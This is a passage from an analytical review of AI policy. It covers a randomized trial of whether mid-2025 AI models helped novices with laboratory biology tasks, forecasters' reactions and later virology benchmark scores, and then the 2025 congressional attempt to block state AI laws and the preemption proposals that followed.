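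The largest laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), came to a very different result. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. For eight weeks, both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory with internet access and without guidance from staff. One group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus that laboratories use to deliver genes. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

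Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

The AI group did better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, with a P value of 0.059. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to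 2.62. AI therefore probably provides a modest benefit, though it may provide none, and a fivefold benefit is very hard to reconcile with the data.

Both studies used models of the same generation, including o3, so the difference in results must come mainly from the tasks and the people doing them. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices cannot always tell when a model is wrong or work out what to ask next. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although interpreting images is a large part of VCT. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong answers. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show how to perform the physical steps. Over the weeks, the AI group came to find AI less useful, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

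### What forecasters made of the result

Before the results were out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict how many participants would complete the core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports their predictions.

| Completing all three core tasks | Without AI | With AI |
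|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were the least accurate, and they overestimated beginners both with and without AI. Experts may find it hard to remember how difficult a technique was before they learned it.

The same people estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Sixty-five of them answered again after seeing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast of the AI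 group's success rate was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030.

An earlier survey had found larger changes. In July 2025, the median expert in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. So experts took such scores seriously, at least before they saw how little the models helped novices in the laboratory.

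### How far the trial reassures

Only nine people finished the core tasks, although Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With so few successes, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect, but a moderate one could easily have gone undetected.

The trial also tested the models of mid-2025 with people who had received four hours of training in their use. Both models and users have since had time to improve. Novices may not be the main worry, because a trained virologist can spot a bad answer and already has the manual skills that the novices lacked. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote for METR that it directly tested only one danger, and that studies of whether AI helps teams of experts would be much harder to run.

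In other respects, the trial was easier than starting from nothing. The participants did not have to find a laboratory or buy materials, and their tasks were separate and partly simplified.

Righetti reached a similar practical conclusion to Hendrycks and Hiscott, arguing that companies should have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed, because safeguards take months to develop. This argument supports CAIS's advice better than the test score does, because it holds even if today's models give novices little help. Righetti also proposed running such trials about twice a year, with benchmarks in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, against an estimated $0.4 million for creating VCT. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped pay for both, according to its *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*.

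### The scores in 2026

In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the original 322 questions. It scored 52.0% and did better than every virologist who had taken the test. Among the models SecureBio had tested, only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

A revised version of VCT with 279 questions followed in July. The American company Reflection used the 107 that need no image to test its new model Beam and twelve other open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4%, and Beam scored 52%. Experts had scored 21.1% on the same questions. These results leave little doubt that open-weight models are now far ahead of individual virologists on written questions. They are not directly comparable with the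 52.0% for GPT-5.5, which also had to interpret images.

CAIS's plan for vetted access does not work for such models. A company can check who uses a model on its own servers, but not who uses a downloaded copy, and anyone with a copy can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", in part because Beam adds little to what comparable open-weight models already make possible. That standard becomes easier to meet as the models already available become more capable.

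## May to July 2025: the attempt to block state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws into the "One Big Beautiful Bill", President Trump's package of tax and spending changes. The *AI Safety Newsletter* covered the moratorium in issues 55, 57 and 58 as Congress repeatedly rewrote it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July, but its supporters soon looked for other ways to block state AI laws.

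### Why the ban was in a budget bill

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. When Congress preempts state rules, it usually replaces them with a national standard. The moratorium would have blocked the states' AI rules without replacing them.

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster. Budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending bills, needs only a simple majority, and Republicans had 53 seats. The Byrd Rule keeps the majority from passing unrelated laws this way. Any senator can object to a provision that doesn't change spending or revenue, or changes them only incidentally. If the objection succeeds, the provision is removed unless 60 senators vote to waive the rule, according to the *Summary of the Byrd Rule*. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on what the rule allows.

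Section 43201 of the House bill therefore began by giving the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernise its computer systems with commercial AI, and the ban followed. Supporters argued that state regulation could interfere with this spending, but MultiState's *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* (2025) reported that some observers doubted this justification. It is hard to see how a state law on hiring software would stop the department from replacing its old computers. In issue 55, the Center for AI Safety wrote that the provision seemed to break the Byrd Rule, which was a sensible reading of the House text. The Senate rewrote the provision to avoid the problem.

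### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the first version of the moratorium by 29 votes to 24, according to Bracy in *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. It forbade states to enforce any law "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The full House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 to 214. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the version it passed limited the ban to systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted provisions that carry a criminal penalty. A committee spokesperson said the exemption would let states keep enforcing their laws against child sexual abuse material.

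The House text also exempted laws that help AI to spread, and it allowed some requirements that apply equally to comparable technology without AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said that states could still use general consumer-protection laws against AI companies, but the wording made this less certain. The copy in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) joins the exemption's conditions with "and", so on a literal reading a general law is exempt only if its main purpose is also to make AI easier to use. A court might still have spared such laws by finding that they do not regulate AI.

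Issue 57 misquotes this text as "restricts, governs or conditions". The bill's wording is "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating", which has a similar meaning. CAIS also did not mention the exemption for criminal penalties, and this omission matters more than the misquotation.

On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee, led by the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, replaced the ban with a funding condition. States would have to suspend their AI rules for ten years to receive money from the federal Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), which had $42.45 billion for extending internet access. The new version also dropped the exemption for criminal penalties (Haykel, 2025, *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*).

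The parliamentarian cleared a revised text on 21 June, then reopened the review because Cruz and Democrats disagreed about how much money the condition covered. Cruz said it applied only to $500 million in new BEAD money, which was separate from the $500 million in the House bill. Democrats said it could apply to the whole programme. The parliamentarian finally ruled that the moratorium complied with the Byrd Rule only if the condition applied to the new money alone. Issue 58 dates this ruling to Wednesday, 25 June. Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025) reported that the parliamentarian asked for a rewrite that night, but Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported that Senate Democrats announced the ruling on Friday, 27 June.

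The ruling greatly reduced what a state would lose by keeping its AI laws. Spread evenly over 50 states, the two sums are:

$42.45 billion / 50 = $849 million and $500 million / 50 = $10 million.

In issue 58, the Center for AI Safety reasoned that some states might have given up the new money to regulate AI. This is convincing for a state that refused the money, but a state that took it might have put much more at risk. The text still before the Senate on 30 June allowed the Commerce Department to take back a state's earlier broadband money if the state accepted any of the new funds and then broke the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). Cruz's office replied that accepting the new funds was voluntary.

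Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, thought in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that a court would most likely read the text as covering all $42.45 billion. They also found that AI companies could probably have sued to stop a state from enforcing its laws, instead of leaving it to the department to withdraw the money. If they were right, the text was still much stronger than the weak incentive the ruling required. Issue 58 does not mention this dispute.

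### What New York stood to lose

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June, while the Senate was considering the moratorium. The Center for AI Safety explained in issue 57 that the act covered models trained with at least $100 million of computing power. It applied to developers that had trained at least one such model and spent $100 million in total on such training, and to anyone who later bought full rights to one. Universities were exempt for academic research. A developer had to publish a safety plan, hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk and disclose major safety incidents, or face penalties.

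| Version of the moratorium | What it would have meant for the RAISE Act |
|---|---|
| House committee, May | New York could not enforce it for ten years |
| House, 22 May | The same, since the act's penalties were civil, not criminal |
| Senate committee, 5 June | New York could enforce it by giving up its BEAD money, about $665 million |
| After the ruling of 27 June | New York could enforce it by giving up its share of the new $500 million |
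| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, 29 June | The same choice, but for five years, with no exemption that fits the act |
| Senate vote, 1 July | No federal obstacle |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to weaken it. The amendments made it similar to SB 53, a California law on transparency at frontier AI companies, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act is due to take effect in January 2027. CAIS had expected New York to become the first state to regulate frontier AI, but California did so first, in September 2025.

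The $100 million threshold came from SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The CAIS Action Fund was one of its co-sponsors. In California, sponsors are the organisations that propose a bill and campaign for it, while a legislator, in this case Scott Wiener, carries it. In the spring of 2025, CAIS traced the companies' demand for preemption back to SB 1047 in issue 55 of the newsletter and compared the RAISE Act with the bill in issue 57. Neither issue mentioned the Action Fund's role.

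This omission is more serious than the misquotation, because CAIS was in effect reporting on its sister organisation's opponents. Issue 55 also describes SB 1047 only as a bill that would have made companies liable for harm. It leaves out the safety measures the bill required, so a reader could have little idea of what the companies had objected to.

### The case for a single set of rules

Supporters of the moratorium thought the states were about to make AI development needlessly hard. A developer normally offers the same model nationwide, so it may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, and no single model can satisfy two states whose rules conflict. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Cruz at a hearing that it was very difficult to imagine complying with 50 different sets of regulation. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce said Europe would never let its member states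 regulate AI by themselves. Supporters also warned that the extra work would slow American companies in their competition with China.

Obernolte also argued that a patchwork of state laws protects the large companies that already dominate, because they can afford lawyers for every state and small companies can't. His other argument was that states defend their own rules once they have written them. He blamed state legislators for the failure of a federal privacy law and expected the same to happen with AI unless Congress stopped them first.

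MultiState was tracking 1,064 AI bills in the 2025 sessions, but most bills never become law. Axios' *State AI bills caught in reconciliation drama* (2025) counted more than 75 measures enacted by 26 states that year and noted that many states were copying each other, which makes conflicts between their laws less likely. The argument about small companies is also weak against the RAISE Act, which applied only to developers that had spent $100 million on training.

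Some opponents of the ban acknowledged that a patchwork of state laws causes real problems. Haykel, who wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepted that preemption could save startups money and make the law clearer. They objected because the ban was so broad and put nothing in place of the laws it would block.

### The case for leaving the states alone

The moratorium threatened a wide range of state laws. Haykel judged that it would probably void an Illinois ban on discriminatory AI in hiring and a Utah law that makes businesses disclose when customers are dealing with AI. MultiState added limits on rent-setting software, and thought that rules for driverless cars and disclaimers on political deepfakes would likely be voided too. About half the states had laws on election deepfakes by then, according to Fortune (2025).

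Congress had passed little that could replace the state laws. Trump had just signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including AI-made ones. But no federal law covered AI in hiring, chatbots for children or the safety of frontier models. Megan Garcia, who was suing a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote that the moratorium would let companies market dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability".

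Many Republicans also objected on principle to Washington taking this power from the states. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders led a majority of Republican governors in a letter against the freeze. On 3 June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states wrote to Congress that it would "cut short democratic discussion of AI policy". They included 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. CAIS wrote in issue 57 that the legislators' letter had come "last week", but it was two weeks old.

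Issue 57 also cites a poll in which 50% of Republican voters opposed the moratorium and 30% supported it. This was probably the survey in Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), which gives the figures as 50% and 31%. Of all 1,022 voters surveyed, 59% opposed the moratorium. Common Sense Media was campaigning against it, and some of the poll's questions were slanted, such as one in which 81% agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The question about the provision itself was more neutral, so its results deserve more weight, though many respondents may never have heard of the moratorium before the poll.

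### How 99 senators came to vote against it

If every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, Cruz could lose only three Republicans and still keep it. MultiState named five who had raised concerns, including Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On Sunday, 29 June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise that shortened the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses.

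Even these laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and companies could have argued that almost any of them did. A requirement to keep chatbots from sexual conversations with children, for example, costs money to carry out, and a court would have had to decide whether the cost was too high. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that the amendment probably failed to protect the laws its drafters meant to exempt.

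Blackburn withdrew the next day, Monday, 30 June. MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill* quotes her statement from that night, which called the language unacceptable to the people who most needed protection. By then she was working with Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, on an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether. In issue 58, CAIS dates the withdrawal a day late, to Tuesday, 1 July, and connects it with reports that Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and others had contacted her.

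Bannon may have influenced Blackburn, and Cruz also blamed "outside interests". But CAIS left out the reason she gave, which the lawyers' reading of the text supports. On Monday she also returned to the position she had taken in May, that Congress could not have a moratorium until it had passed protections of its own.

The Senate voted to remove the provision after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in the Associated Press article *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that Cruz had withdrawn the compromise and voted for removal himself. The margin therefore exaggerates how unpopular the idea was in the Senate. The moratorium had a real chance of passing until Blackburn changed sides, and most Republicans had shown no public sign of opposing it.

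### The defense bill and the executive order

In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that supporters of preemption had two ways to try again, another reconciliation bill or a bipartisan compromise, and considered the compromise particularly unlikely. Supporters first tried a different route. In November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and his allies looked for a way to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military bill that Congress almost always passes. A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies found that 57% of Americans opposed the plan and 19% supported it (*Poll Americans reject AI preemption in NDAA 3 to 1*). Congress left preemption out of the final bill.

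On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some of their remaining BEAD money. The order revived the Senate's idea of using broadband funds to pressure states, but did so without a vote in Congress.

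An order to federal agencies cannot repeal a state law. To block one, the administration has to persuade a court that it conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, which is hard when Congress has passed so little on AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has contested every federal preemption move since the order, makes this argument in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The threat of a lawsuit or lost funding might still discourage a state from legislating. But six months after the order, states were regulating AI more and more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

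### The bills of 2026

A draft of the bipartisan compromise that Carnegie had thought unlikely appeared in June 2026. Obernolte wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had attacked the moratorium a year earlier as "blanket immunity" for tech companies. According to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), it would preempt state AI laws for three years and set up a federal approach to AI governance. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

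Blackburn also wrote her own federal bill, with protections for children and creators. Its full title, which begins *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, refers to eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos", and its initials spell TRUMP AMERICA AI. The bill fits her position in 2025, when she objected to blocking state laws before Congress had acted, but not to federal preemption itself.

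In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), the bill set thresholds of 10²⁵ computing operations and $500 million in revenue. A court could block a model for 45 days, but only if the government first showed that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also override some state laws.

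Safety advocates were angry, partly because they had expected more of Anthropic. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another bill by Obernolte and Trahan, and argued that it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that lawmakers had asked to see its proposals in the form of a bill and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was unconvinced, and replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that a draft shown to Congress becomes the starting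 point for negotiation, so a weak one does damage even if the company that wrote it would accept a stronger one.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Many of the new members want stricter rules for AI, but Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects this to favour light regulation. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think a federal standard is possible but do not expect the patchwork of state laws to disappear. In the most likely deal, Democrats would get national safety rules and Trump would get some preemption of state laws. They would still have to agree on which state laws to override and whether the federal rules are strong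 enough to justify overriding them.
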